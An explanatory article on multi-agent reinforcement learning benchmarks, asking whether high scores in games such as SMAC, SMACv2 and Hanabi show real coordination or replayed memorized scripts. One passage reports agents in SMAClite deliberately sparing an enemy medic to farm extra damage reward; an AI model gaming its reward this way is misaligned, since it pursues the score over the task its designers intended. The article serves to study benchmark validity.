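# Telling Real Coordination from Memorized Scripts in Multi-Agent AI Benchmarks

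## What is coordination, and what is a memorized script?

A multi-agent benchmark is a standard task that researchers use to compare how well teams of artificial agents act together. The agents may control soldiers in a video game, cooks in a simulated kitchen or players in a card game, and the team usually receives a single score. A team can earn a high score by coordinating, in the everyday sense of adjusting to one another. It can also earn one by replaying a fixed sequence of moves that its members learned together, much as two actors can get through a dialogue without listening, so a high score alone does not show that the agents coordinate. Telling the two cases apart requires some terms from reinforcement learning and a few from game theory.

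### Agents, rewards and the standard model

In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

Q-learning, the best-known method of one large family, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a): how much reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and lands in situation s′. It then changes one entry of the table:

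Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the reward just received to the best estimate available from the new situation. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close, and the discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. Policy gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises the reward. Having several learners complicates learning because each agent's surroundings include the other agents, whose behaviour is also changing.

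In a small hypothetical game, two agents play ten rounds. In each round, both choose L or R at the same time, and the team scores a point if the choices match. Each agent then sees the other's choice.

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in some state, which the agents may see only in part. All of them act at once, each relying on what it alone has observed. Their joint action moves the world to a new state, possibly with an element of chance. Each agent then gets a new private observation, and the whole team gets one shared reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the model as a tuple of nine parts. With a small change of notation it is ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, and the L/R game fills it in like this:

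| Part | Meaning | In the L/R game |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | two |
| S | the states, with a probability for each starting state | the round number and the last pair of moves |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | L or R |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | no chance involved |
| R | the shared reward | 1 for a match, 0 otherwise |
| Ωᵢ | the possible observations of agent i | the partner's last move |
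| O | the probability of each observation, given the joint action and the new state | no chance involved |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 10 |
| γ | the discount factor | 1 |

A policy in a Dec-POMDP maps an agent's whole history of actions and observations to its next action, because that history may help reveal hidden parts of the state. By Amato's counting formula, an agent in the L/R game can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different observation histories. A deterministic policy picks L or R for each history, so each agent has 2¹⁰²³ such policies. For Dec-POMDPs in general, the computation needed to find the best joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case.

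### Scripts, and why they can be enough

An open-loop policy depends only on the time step and on which agent is acting, so it replays a script. A closed-loop policy depends on what the agent observes. In the L/R game, each agent has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 open-loop policies, a tiny fraction of its possible policies, but these are enough to achieve the best possible score. For example, two agents that both play LRLRLRLRLR match in every round.

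The example illustrates a general fact. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) points out that if a task always starts in the same state and involves no chance, some open-loop joint policy, meaning one that ignores observations, is optimal. However the agents choose their actions, the sequence of joint actions alone determines the reward. One can therefore write down the best sequence, give each agent its part, and remove the observations without reducing the reward. Ellis and colleagues used this fact to test a popular StarCraft benchmark, and found that agents trained to see only the time step and their own identity could still win games in many of its scenarios.

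How would anyone notice? The usual way to evaluate a team is self-play, which means testing agents with the partners they trained with. Cross-play pairs them with partners from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard formulas. Write J for the expected total reward of a team. If one training run produces the pair π = (π¹, π²) and another produces ρ = (ρ¹, ρ²), the self-play score of the first pair is J(π¹, π²), and the cross-play score of the two runs is

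XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²) ]

Cross-play pairs a player from one run with a player from another, in both seatings, and the evaluator averages the scores. The self-play–cross-play gap is the difference between the average self-play and average cross-play scores. Researchers interpret a large gap as reliance on conventions, which in this literature are arbitrary patterns of joint behaviour that work because all the agents learned them together.

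Suppose now that five training runs of the L/R game had each produced two copies of one policy. Two of the five policies are alternating scripts, one always plays L, and two are copiers, which make a fixed first move and then repeat whatever the partner did last. The scores out of ten are:

| | LRLR… | RLRL… | Always L | Copier, starts R | Copier, starts L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LRLR…** | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
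| **RLRL…** | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Always L** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| **Copier, starts R** | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| **Copier, starts L** | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Every policy gets a perfect score in self-play, shown on the diagonal. The script LRLR… falls to 5 with a partner that always plays L and to 0 with the opposite script. The copier that starts with R scores 9 with the partner that always plays L, because it misses only the first round and then switches to L. So a perfect self-play score is not evidence that a policy responds to its partner. Even a full recording of the self-play games would not help, because two copiers that start with R play R ten times, as two agents scripted to always play R would. The copier and the script behave differently only when the partner plays L.

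Responding to a partner does not guarantee success either. Two copiers that start with different moves keep swapping them and score 0, even though each responds to the other every round. A copier also scores very poorly with an alternating script, because it always repeats the script's previous move. The average cross-play score for this hand-picked set is 3.1, below the 5 that an agent could expect from tossing a coin. The policy that always plays L has the highest cross-play average, 7.25. It ignores its partner's moves but does well because it is easy to follow. A good cross-play score for one agent may therefore reflect its partners' ability to adapt.

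There are better ways to respond. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analyse repeated games in which players use precedent to reach and maintain coordination. A similar rule for the L/R game would be to choose at random until the first match and then repeat the matching move. Two agents that follow this rule lose about one round on average, so they score about 9 without agreeing on L or R in advance.

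### One score, three claims

A score of 10 shows that the joint outcome is good, but not that the agents react to their environment or to each other. Two identical scripts get a good outcome without reacting to anything, and two mismatched copiers get a bad outcome even though they react to each other.

Reacting to the environment is also different from reacting to a partner. In a variation on the game, a lamp in the room shows L or R at random before each round, and the agents score a point only if both play that letter. No script can now average more than 5, while two agents that watch the lamp score 10. Their policies are closed-loop, but neither agent would act differently if its partner vanished. Traffic lights coordinate drivers in much the same way. Adding randomness to a benchmark task therefore rules out scripts, but each agent may still be able to solve the task without responding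 to its partner.

In another version of the game, the lamp picks one letter at random for the whole game, and only the first agent can see it. The second agent sees only the first agent's moves. If it ignores them, it will average 5, whatever else it does. If it guesses once and then copies, the team averages 9.5. Here a high score does show that one agent responds to the other, because there is no other way to get one. Responding to a partner, in this sense, means choosing differently because of what the partner does or knows. This is what people want to know about when they ask whether a benchmark measures real coordination.

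Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, draw similar distinctions using statistics on trained agents. They separately measure how much an agent's action depends on its current observation, how strongly two agents' simultaneous actions are associated beyond what their observations explain, and how much one agent's past helps predict the other's next move. In practice, these measures can diverge. All three measure statistical dependence, which is weaker evidence than changing the partner and observing the effect.

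### Is a shared script a lesser kind of coordination?

Following a memorized script is arguably a form of coordination. On a production line, one worker may swing a part into place every sixty seconds while another reaches out to bolt it down, and neither needs to look up. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) describe routines as a form of coordination that organisations often use. Routines also save effort. People on a pavement could avoid collisions by watching one another and stepping aside, but, as *Convention for One* (2026) observes, a habit of keeping to one side makes the walk less demanding for everybody.

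The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such habits in his 1969 book *Convention*. His central example is almost the same as the L/R game, with two people who choose between two options and gain only if they choose alike. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary and self-perpetuating solution to a recurring problem of this kind, like driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his full definition, which requires more than regular behaviour. Everyone must conform to the pattern, expect the others to conform, and have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Each person must prefer general conformity provided that nearly everyone else conforms, and must be someone who would equally have preferred conformity to some rival pattern if nearly everyone had followed that one. All of this must also be common knowledge,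 meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Two agents replaying LRLR… show the regularity and arbitrariness in Lewis's definition, since 1,023 other scripts would have worked as well, but neither agent's behavior is conditional on the other's. A driver who keeps right in France because others do will keep left in Britain, whereas a script runs unchanged whatever the partner does. Memorized scripts therefore fit Lewis's definition only in part. Whether they count as conventions depends on how much of the definition one keeps, and critics have attacked nearly every clause. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore object to the common-knowledge requirement. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as in an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. Research on artificial agents uses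 an even less demanding definition. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) treats a convention as a set of policies that earn high rewards when paired with one another, without mentioning expectations. By that definition, two matching scripts are a convention, and it would be odd to deny that they coordinate.

Whether we call a behaviour coordination or a script matters less than what we want to infer from the score. If the same agents will do the same job under the same conditions, a script is fine and may be the simplest solution. It becomes a problem when the partners change. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and try to predict what the others will choose, seeing only the previous moves of two neighbours. Agents with memory averaged 9.97. "Blind" agents, which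 received no observations, still averaged about 9 because the four had settled into fixed habits that were easy to predict. When two of the four were replaced with programs that followed their own rules, every type of agent dropped to between 4 and 5, including those that could see. But when agents trained from the start with partners that cycled through their moves from a random starting point, the ones with memory learned to track the cycle and the blind ones failed. The sighted agents could therefore learn to respond to their partners, but the original game didn't require it.

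An agent following a memorized script barely uses its observations, so it loses little when its sensors become noisy. But it has trouble when the layout or timing of the task changes. If a part arrives late on a production line, for example, the agent still reaches for it at the scheduled time.

The inference matters most in cases of collusion. Suppose two shops let software set their prices, and both prices stay high. If each program would respond to a price cut by the other with a cut of its own, the threat of that response could be keeping prices high. If each program has settled on a high price and ignores its rival, either shop could undercut the other without provoking a response. The price records may look identical in both cases, just as the copiers' games look identical to those of a constant script.

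Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the property the test is named after. If two memorized scripts can reach the top score on a coordination benchmark, the benchmark may measure team reward accurately and still have poor construct validity as a test of whether agents respond to each other.

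## Can StarCraft benchmarks be won by agents that see nothing?

StarCraft II is a strategy video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) kept only the fighting and turned it into a test of cooperation. One player normally directs a whole army, but in SMAC each soldier has its own agent, which sees only the units within a certain distance and decides for itself whether to move, stop or attack a particular enemy. The agents earn a shared reward for the damage they do and a bonus for winning. Researchers usually report the win rate, which is the share of test battles in which the team destroys every enemy before time runs out.

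The first release had 22 battles, or maps, most of them named for the armies involved. In 3s5z, three Stalkers and five Zealots fight an identical force, and in 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six. Winning usually takes focus fire, in which all the soldiers shoot at one enemy until it dies and then turn to the next. Some maps need a special trick, such as corridor, where six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings cannot surround them. This looks like teamwork, and Samvelyan and colleagues designed the maps to test how well independent agents learn to coordinate.

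Before SMAC, most papers on cooperative agents used small problems of their own, which made progress hard to measure. SMAC soon became the default benchmark. A few years later, Ellis and colleagues counted more than 600 citations, and the best algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most maps. The researchers took these win rates as a sign that SMAC was becoming less useful as a benchmark. They also found that on many maps the agents hardly needed to see the battle, which was a deeper problem.

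### Why a fixed start lets a script win

After each SMAC battle, the program puts all the units back in their original places with full health. The enemy is predictable too. While building SMAClite, a lightweight copy of SMAC, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) doubted that the enemy soldiers were as clever as their "very difficult" setting suggested. On three maps, they kept the random seed constant and changed the difficulty level. The enemy behaved the same way each time, even with the computer opponent removed altogether. The enemy units had a single order, written into the map file, to march towards a certain point and attack whatever they met on the way. Samvelyan and colleagues had written that the difficulty setting did matter, but the comparison of otherwise identical battles is stronger evidence.

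With a fixed start and no chance, as noted earlier, some script is always optimal. The proof takes four steps, with s₀ for the starting state and T for the rule that gives the next one:

1. The first joint action, a₀, determines the next state, s₁ = T(s₀, a₀). The second determines s₂ = T(s₁, a₁), and so on to the end.
2. The whole list of joint actions, a = (a₀, a₁, a₂, …), therefore determines the total reward, F(a).
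3. Whatever the agents observe and however they decide, they end up carrying out some list of joint actions. If their observations or decisions involve chance, they carry out each list a with some probability P(a), and their expected reward is the average J = Σ P(a) F(a).
4. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so J ≤ max F(a). There are finitely many lists, so at least one reaches the maximum. Giving each agent its own part of that list produces a script that no other policy can beat.

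The game involves some chance, so the argument holds only approximately for SMAC. A script that wins when everything goes as expected will win at least as often as that happens. The argument also shows only that a good script exists, and a learning algorithm may fail to find it.

Single-agent researchers had met the same problem in Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) uses an algorithm named the Brute to show that an agent can score well by exploiting the games' determinism. The paper proposes "sticky actions", which make the game ignore the agent's latest choice at random and repeat its previous action. One repeated action can derail a memorized sequence, but an agent that watches the screen has a chance to recover. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, they usually lowered scores but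 didn't change which of two well-known algorithms did better.

### Training agents without observations

Ellis and colleagues tested SMAC with two leading methods, MAPPO and QMIX. MAPPO is a policy gradient method with a critic, a second network that sees the whole battlefield during training and estimates how much reward is still to come. QMIX is a Q-learning method in which each agent learns its own value function and a mixing network combines these into a value for the team. The team value never falls when an individual value rises, so each agent can choose the action it values most. Like MAPPO, QMIX uses the full state of the battle in training but not in the test battles.

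Ellis and colleagues trained sighted agents, which received the usual observations and the time step, and blind agents, which received only the time step and their own identity. On four maps (2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane), blind MAPPO agents won as often as sighted ones. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, sighted agents won much more often, although blind agents still won many battles. The researchers then tried blind QMIX on the maps that blind MAPPO had not completely solved. It did well on MMM2, a battle between mixed forces with medics, and on 2c_vs_64zg, where two Colossi face 64 Zerglings. Neither method learned a good blind policy on 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z or corridor.

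Overall, the blind agents did significantly worse than the sighted ones, so observations do help in SMAC. But blind agents failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. Although a blind agent's win shows that a map has a shortcut, a loss doesn't rule one out, even on those four maps, because the algorithm may have missed it. Blind MAPPO, for example, learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, and someone who had tried only MAPPO might have concluded that the map required sight.

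The results also show that a map can be hard without requiring agents to respond to anything. In the original 2019 tests, QMIX had a median win rate of 16% on 3s5z, and Samvelyan and colleagues classed the map as hard. Blind MAPPO agents later matched sighted ones on it. The difficulty lay in discovering a good sequence of actions, and agents that had found one could largely repeat it. Another map, bane_vs_bane, seems to be easy for almost any agent. Michalski and colleagues took agents from the very beginning of training in their own simulator and tested them in SMAC, where they earned an average of 18.97 on this map, out of a full score of about 20.

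The blind agents still received some information about the battle, because Ellis and colleagues left SMAC's "available actions mask" in place. The mask lists the actions an agent can currently take, and it includes an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is within shooting range. With the mask, a blind agent that strongly prefers to attack enemy 3 and otherwise moves east will walk east until enemy 3 comes within range and then open fire, as if it had seen the enemy coming. Some of the blind agents' victories may therefore have depended on more than a fixed script, which weakens the claim that SMAC can be won by replaying fixed actions. But this does little to support the claim that SMAC tests teamwork, since for most units the mask gives information about enemies and none about teammates.

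### Predicting the outcome from the clock

In another test, Ellis and colleagues looked at what trained agents had learned. They recorded thousands of battles fought by QMIX teams that could see, along with the team value that QMIX calculated at each step. They then trained a new network to predict these values from the recordings with some of the information hidden. If the network could predict the values with everything hidden, it had to be relying on the time step.

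It did so fairly well. In corridor, for instance, the average value was 7.0 and the typical error was 0.55, or 7.8%. The errors for eight of the maps are below, each as a percentage of the average value. (The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

| Map | Blind agents in training | Error with everything hidden | Error with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
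| 27m_vs_30m | won many battles | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| 8m_vs_9m | won many battles | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | did well with QMIX only | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MMM2 | did well with QMIX | 8% | 3.8% |
| corridor | no good policy | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | no good policy | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 6h_vs_8z | no good policy | 12% | 5.2% |
| 5m_vs_6m | no good policy | 21% | 14% |

Ellis and colleagues concluded that observations add little to the value estimates, and that SMAC does not require complex closed-loop policies. The two maps with the largest errors are among those on which the blind agents failed. But the blind agents also failed on corridor, which has about the same error as MMM2, where blind QMIX did well.

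One reason for the mismatch is that predicting the outcome is different from knowing what to do. In the game where a lamp shows the right letter before each round, agents that watch the lamp always score, so the value of their position is the number of rounds left. A network could predict that value perfectly from the clock, but without the lamp the agents would have to guess the letter. Information can also help predict the outcome without changing the best action. For example, a wounded team has worse prospects than a healthy one, even if both should do the same thing. The blind training runs are therefore better evidence of a shortcut, because they measure whether agents can win.

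### SMACv2: random teams and positions

Ellis and colleagues then built a new version, SMACv2, with three changes. First, it draws the soldiers at random for each battle. Each map uses units from one of StarCraft's three races, the Protoss, Terran and Zerg. Two common unit types each have a 45% chance of filling each place in the team, and a special type, such as the Terran medic, has a 10% chance. Both sides get the same types, apart from any extra enemies. A team of five has 21 possible line-ups, even ignoring order.

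SMACv2 also changes where the units start. In some battles, it scatters the team over one side of the map and places the enemies in a mirror image on the other. In others, the team starts in the middle and enemies approach along the diagonals. SMACv2 also gives units sight and attack ranges close to their real ones in StarCraft, whereas the original SMAC gave every unit the same ranges. There are 15 standard maps, five for each race, in which the agents control between 5 and 20 units.

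With random starts, the proof that a script is optimal no longer holds, because the same list of actions leads to different results in different battles. A single script might still in principle beat most of the possible enemies, so Ellis and colleagues ran the test again with blind MAPPO agents. After ten million training steps, these agents had not learned a good policy on any map. MAPPO and QMIX agents that could see won roughly half their battles on maps with equal numbers, but very few when 20 soldiers faced 23. The blind agents' failure is more convincing here than on the original maps, because random starts give a good reason to expect it. The blind agents were otherwise identical to ordinary MAPPO agents, so they presumably failed even with access to the list of available actions.

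The value-prediction test gave similar results. Hiding everything raised the error by 12 to 18 percentage points on the five-soldier maps, compared with at most 7 points on the original maps.

Most of the new difficulty in SMACv2 comes from the random starting positions. When Ellis and colleagues removed them from the five-soldier maps, sighted MAPPO agents won almost every battle. The variety of unit types also mattered a good deal, while the more realistic ranges mattered little. Ellis and colleagues also found that agents without memory could still learn reasonable policies, and concluded that the main challenge of SMACv2 is coping with many different fights. That is useful to test, but a lone agent could face the same challenge.

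### Hiding enemies from some of the team

Ellis and colleagues knew that random battles might not be enough. They say a task has meaningful partial observability only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other agent cannot see or infer alone. In the original SMAC, soldiers start close together and see further than they can shoot, so teammates mostly see the same things. A soldier can manage without communication by walking into range and attacking whatever is there.

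The Extended Partial Observability challenge, or EPO, is an optional addition to SMACv2 that removes some of this shared view. The first agent to spot an enemy sees it as usual. For every other agent, a random draw with success probability p decides whether the agent can see that enemy. An agent whose draw fails can't see the enemy even at close range. If the first spotter dies, the next agent to come within sight of the enemy always sees it, and the program draws again for the rest. At p = 1, all agents can see every enemy within range. At p = 0, the recommended setting, only one agent at a time can see each enemy.

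EPO also removes the list of available actions, from which an agent could learn that an enemy it could not see was within attack range. Without the list, an attack on an enemy out of range has no effect. When Ellis and colleagues left the list in place, the results for p = 0 and p = 1 were almost the same. They also gave the agents an extra soldier, so that six face five, because in even battles the agents seemed too busy with basic problems for the choice of target to make much difference.

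With these changes, agents came close to solving the task in several cases at p = 1, but struggled to win even a modest share of battles at p = 0. Results at p = 0.5 were about as bad as at p = 0. Hiding enemies reduced QMIX's performance less than MAPPO's.

EPO resembles the version of the lamp game in which only one agent can see the lamp, except that we don't know how well a responsive partner can do in EPO. The gap between scores at p = 1 and p = 0 shows that the hidden information is valuable, but agents may not be able to recover all of it by watching their teammates. A low score at p = 0 could therefore mean that the agents failed to respond to one another, or that responding would not have helped enough. A high score would be much more informative, particularly if it fell when the teammates' movements were also hidden.

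### Does watching the enemy mean responding to teammates?

On the standard SMACv2 maps, agents have to observe something, but not necessarily each other. If every soldier attacks the weakest enemy it can see, and they all see the same enemies, they will all choose the same target and produce perfect focus fire without observing their teammates. Ellis and colleagues found that enemy health was the most important single feature for predicting value, which is what we would expect if agents used it as a common signal.

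The analogy with traffic lights is imperfect because soldiers change the signal they respond to. If one soldier wounds an enemy and another attacks it because it is wounded, the second has chosen differently because of what the first did. By the definition used here, that is a response to a partner, but a very undemanding one. The second soldier would do the same whatever had caused the wound, and it needs no idea of what its teammate is doing or knows.

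Ellis and colleagues also hid teammates and enemies separately. On 2c_vs_64zg, where two Colossi fight 64 Zerglings, hiding everything about the enemies raised the prediction error by 5.2 percentage points, while hiding everything about the teammate raised it by only 0.2. Hiding teammates had a larger effect in SMACv2, raising the error by 4.2 to 5.0 points on the three five-soldier maps, compared with 5.5 to 7.4 for hiding enemies. On the original maps, the largest increase from hiding teammates was 3.5 points.

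This suggests that SMACv2 did make teammates more relevant, but the evidence has the same weakness as all value-prediction tests, because healthy teammates are a sign that the battle is going well even if an agent ignores them. A later audit of agents' actions by Tessera and colleagues found information flow between teammates in 67% of both old and new StarCraft-style maps.

A more direct test would train agents that can see enemies but not teammates, and check whether they win as often as before. Another test is to change the teammates. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) does this on SMAC by making trained agents fight alongside soldiers that follow unfamiliar policies. But an agent that merely attacks the weakest enemy might also do well in such a team, so success would not show that an agent coordinates. The test would also need to check whether the agent behaves differently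 with different teammates when the enemies are in the same condition.

### Other ways to repair SMAC

In *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023) introduced MessySMAC, which keeps the original maps so that researchers can compare the same battle with and without randomness. It adds randomness in two ways. Each measurement an agent receives may change its sign, with a 15% chance in the main experiments, so an enemy to the east may appear to be in the west. The soldiers also take random steps before the battle officially begins. Ten such steps take about five seconds of game time, and the enemy may already be attacking.

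The false measurements cannot hurt a script, because it does not use them, and they may even give it an advantage over agents that do. Only the random opening makes the agents' situation unpredictable. Phan and colleagues plotted observations from the first steps of 1,000 battles and found that a random opening made it much harder to predict the agents' observations from the time step. This is good evidence that the battles vary more, though it is less direct than training a blind agent and watching it fail.

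MessySMAC made the maps harder. Win rates fell for all four methods tested as either kind of disorder increased, and MAPPO made notable progress on only one of six maps. Phan and colleagues' own method performed best. In training, it replaces the true state of the battle with a summary of what the agents remember. The advantage is that it learns values from the information the agents will actually have.

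Other researchers have changed the enemy, which in SMAC and SMACv2 follows a program and cannot learn. SMAC-HARD, which *MARPO* (2025) uses alongside the original maps, has enemies that switch at random between several scripted strategies. It also allows learning agents to control the enemy army. *SLICR* (2026) tests agents against strategies they did not meet in training. On the map 2s3z, these unfamiliar opponents include teams trained with a different algorithm and the built-in computer player at a higher difficulty level. The trained teams are probably the better test, because changing the difficulty level made no difference on the three original maps that Michalski and colleagues checked. However, success against an unfamiliar enemy does not show that agents can adapt to a new teammate.

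Maps can also require agents to communicate. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMACv2 and SMAC-Comm, a set of such maps. In one SMAC-Comm map, ten exploding Banelings and one Overseer, a flying scout, have to deal with a single enemy.

### How researchers use SMACv2 today

Papers from 2026 often still use the original SMAC alongside SMACv2, and they tend to give the older maps more prominence. The main results of *QSIM* (2026) cover eight of these maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, and its SMACv2 results are in an appendix. *STAIRS-Former* (2026), which trains agents on recordings of earlier battles, treats SMACv2 as a supplementary benchmark. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) bases its main table on the original SMAC and gives SMACv2 results from shorter training runs.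 It acknowledges that agents can partly solve the original maps while making little use of their observations.

Averages can hide the difference. *MAGIC* (2026) reports an average win rate of 86.0% for its new method over six maps, but only one of them comes from SMACv2. On that map, with five Protoss units on each side, the method wins 66.5% of battles, compared with 47.5% for MAPPO and 36.8% for QMIX. On 3s5z, where blind agents had already matched sighted ones, all three methods win more than 92%.

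Researchers who use SMACv2 commonly choose the three maps with five soldiers on each side, one for each race, as in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These maps do not use the EPO rules, which have their own six-against-five maps. This distinction is easy to miss. In their 2025 paper on the Markov property, Tessera and colleagues describe SMACv2 in general as enforcing meaningful partial observability, but Ellis and colleagues introduced EPO specifically to ensure it.

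Many studies now use SMAX, a much faster imitation of StarCraft that runs on graphics processors, instead of the game itself. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) describes SMAX's maps, which include copies of the original maps and random battles in the style of SMACv2. A result "on SMAX" may therefore come from either kind. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses three of the original maps and one with ten randomly chosen soldiers.

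The usual score is still the average win rate, often over a few training runs. Samvelyan and colleagues recommended reporting the median of more than ten runs to limit the effect of outliers. *GRASP* (2026) uses three runs of up to ten million steps on both SMAC and SMACv2. On the SMAC map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, its method wins 78% of battles on average, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. With so much variation between runs, a ten-point difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

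It is unclear whether winning is the right thing to measure. The agents learn to maximise reward, most of which may come from doing damage. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as often, and argues that reward is the better measure because agents are trained to maximise it. Reward is a reasonable measure for comparing learning algorithms, but it can be a poor measure of how well a team fights. In SMAClite, where the reward for damage has no upper limit, Michalski and colleagues found that agents on one map deliberately left the enemy medic until last so that they could earn more reward by wounding the units it had healed.

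Agents built on language models have also been tested in these battles. In *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Li, Zhao and Pajarinen (2026) gave each soldier a model that reads text and images and writes short programs to control it. Using models from 2024, the team won 57% of battles on the five-soldier Protoss map, against 27% for QMIX, but had little success with the Zerg. *MAGIC* reports a figure for QMIX ten points higher on the same map, so comparing win rates across papers is risky. The team also had help that ordinary SMACv2 agents lack. Its soldiers started with a library of tactics extracted from recordings of MAPPO agents, and they could report enemies to teammates who were too far away to see them. This sharing lets soldiers respond to what their partners see, but the win rate does not show how much they relied on it.

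## Does failing with a new partner mean that agents cannot coordinate?

Besides taking away an agent's observations, researchers can expose a memorized script through cross-play, which replaces the agent's training partner with one from a different training run. A drop in score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents cannot coordinate, although researchers often interpret it that way. Agents that coordinate closely with each other may be unable to work with anyone else, and agents can fail with new partners even when there is nothing to agree on.

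### The cross-play matrix

Researchers call a table of pairings like the one for the L/R game a cross-play matrix. Its entry Xᵢⱼ is the score of the first player from run i with the second player from run j. The runs usually use one algorithm and differ only in their random seeds. For S runs, the two averages behind the self-play–cross-play gap are

average self-play = (1/S) Σ Xᵢᵢ

average cross-play = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ Xᵢⱼ, over all pairs with i ≠ j

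In the L/R table, the averages were 10 on the diagonal and 3.1 elsewhere, a gap of 6.9.

These averages are less reliable than the number of entries suggests, because each agent appears in many pairings. The policy that always plays L takes part in 8 of the 20 mixed pairings in the L/R table, and without it the cross-play average would fall from 3.1 to 0.33. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual error bars treat the entries as independent. Their remedy is to use each trained team in only one pairing, which requires more training runs. Wolski and colleagues found three noticeably weak agents in one group of eight. In a full matrix, those three would take part in 36 of the 56 mixed pairings.

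### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and five ranks. The team tries to build a stack of each colour in rank order and scores a point for each card, up to 25. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Hints are scarce, so players benefit from giving them extra meaning. For example, two players might agree that any hint about blue means "play your newest card".

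Agents that train together invent such codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs, with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading learning method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one case, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean that its partner should discard its first card, but an unfamiliar partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

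Hu and colleagues wanted agents to be good at zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. They explain their approach with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 with their own partners. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so a stranger will have chosen the same one only a ninth of the time, and the average cross-play score is about 0.11. The sensible choice is the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out.

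Other-Play makes agents discover this by relabelling the game at random during training. If φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, the method looks for the policy that maximises

J_OP(π) = the average, over all φ, of J(π¹, φ(π²))

If an agent always pulls the third lever, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so they score 1/9 on average. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so an agent that pulls it scores 0.9 every time. In Hanabi, the interchangeable labels are the colours. Each agent trains with its own random recolouring of the cards, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

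Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task (AUX), in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. Both changes raised cross-play scores a great deal and left self-play scores almost unchanged:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with AUX and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

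Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of those games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so partners from the same training method can be a much easier test than people.

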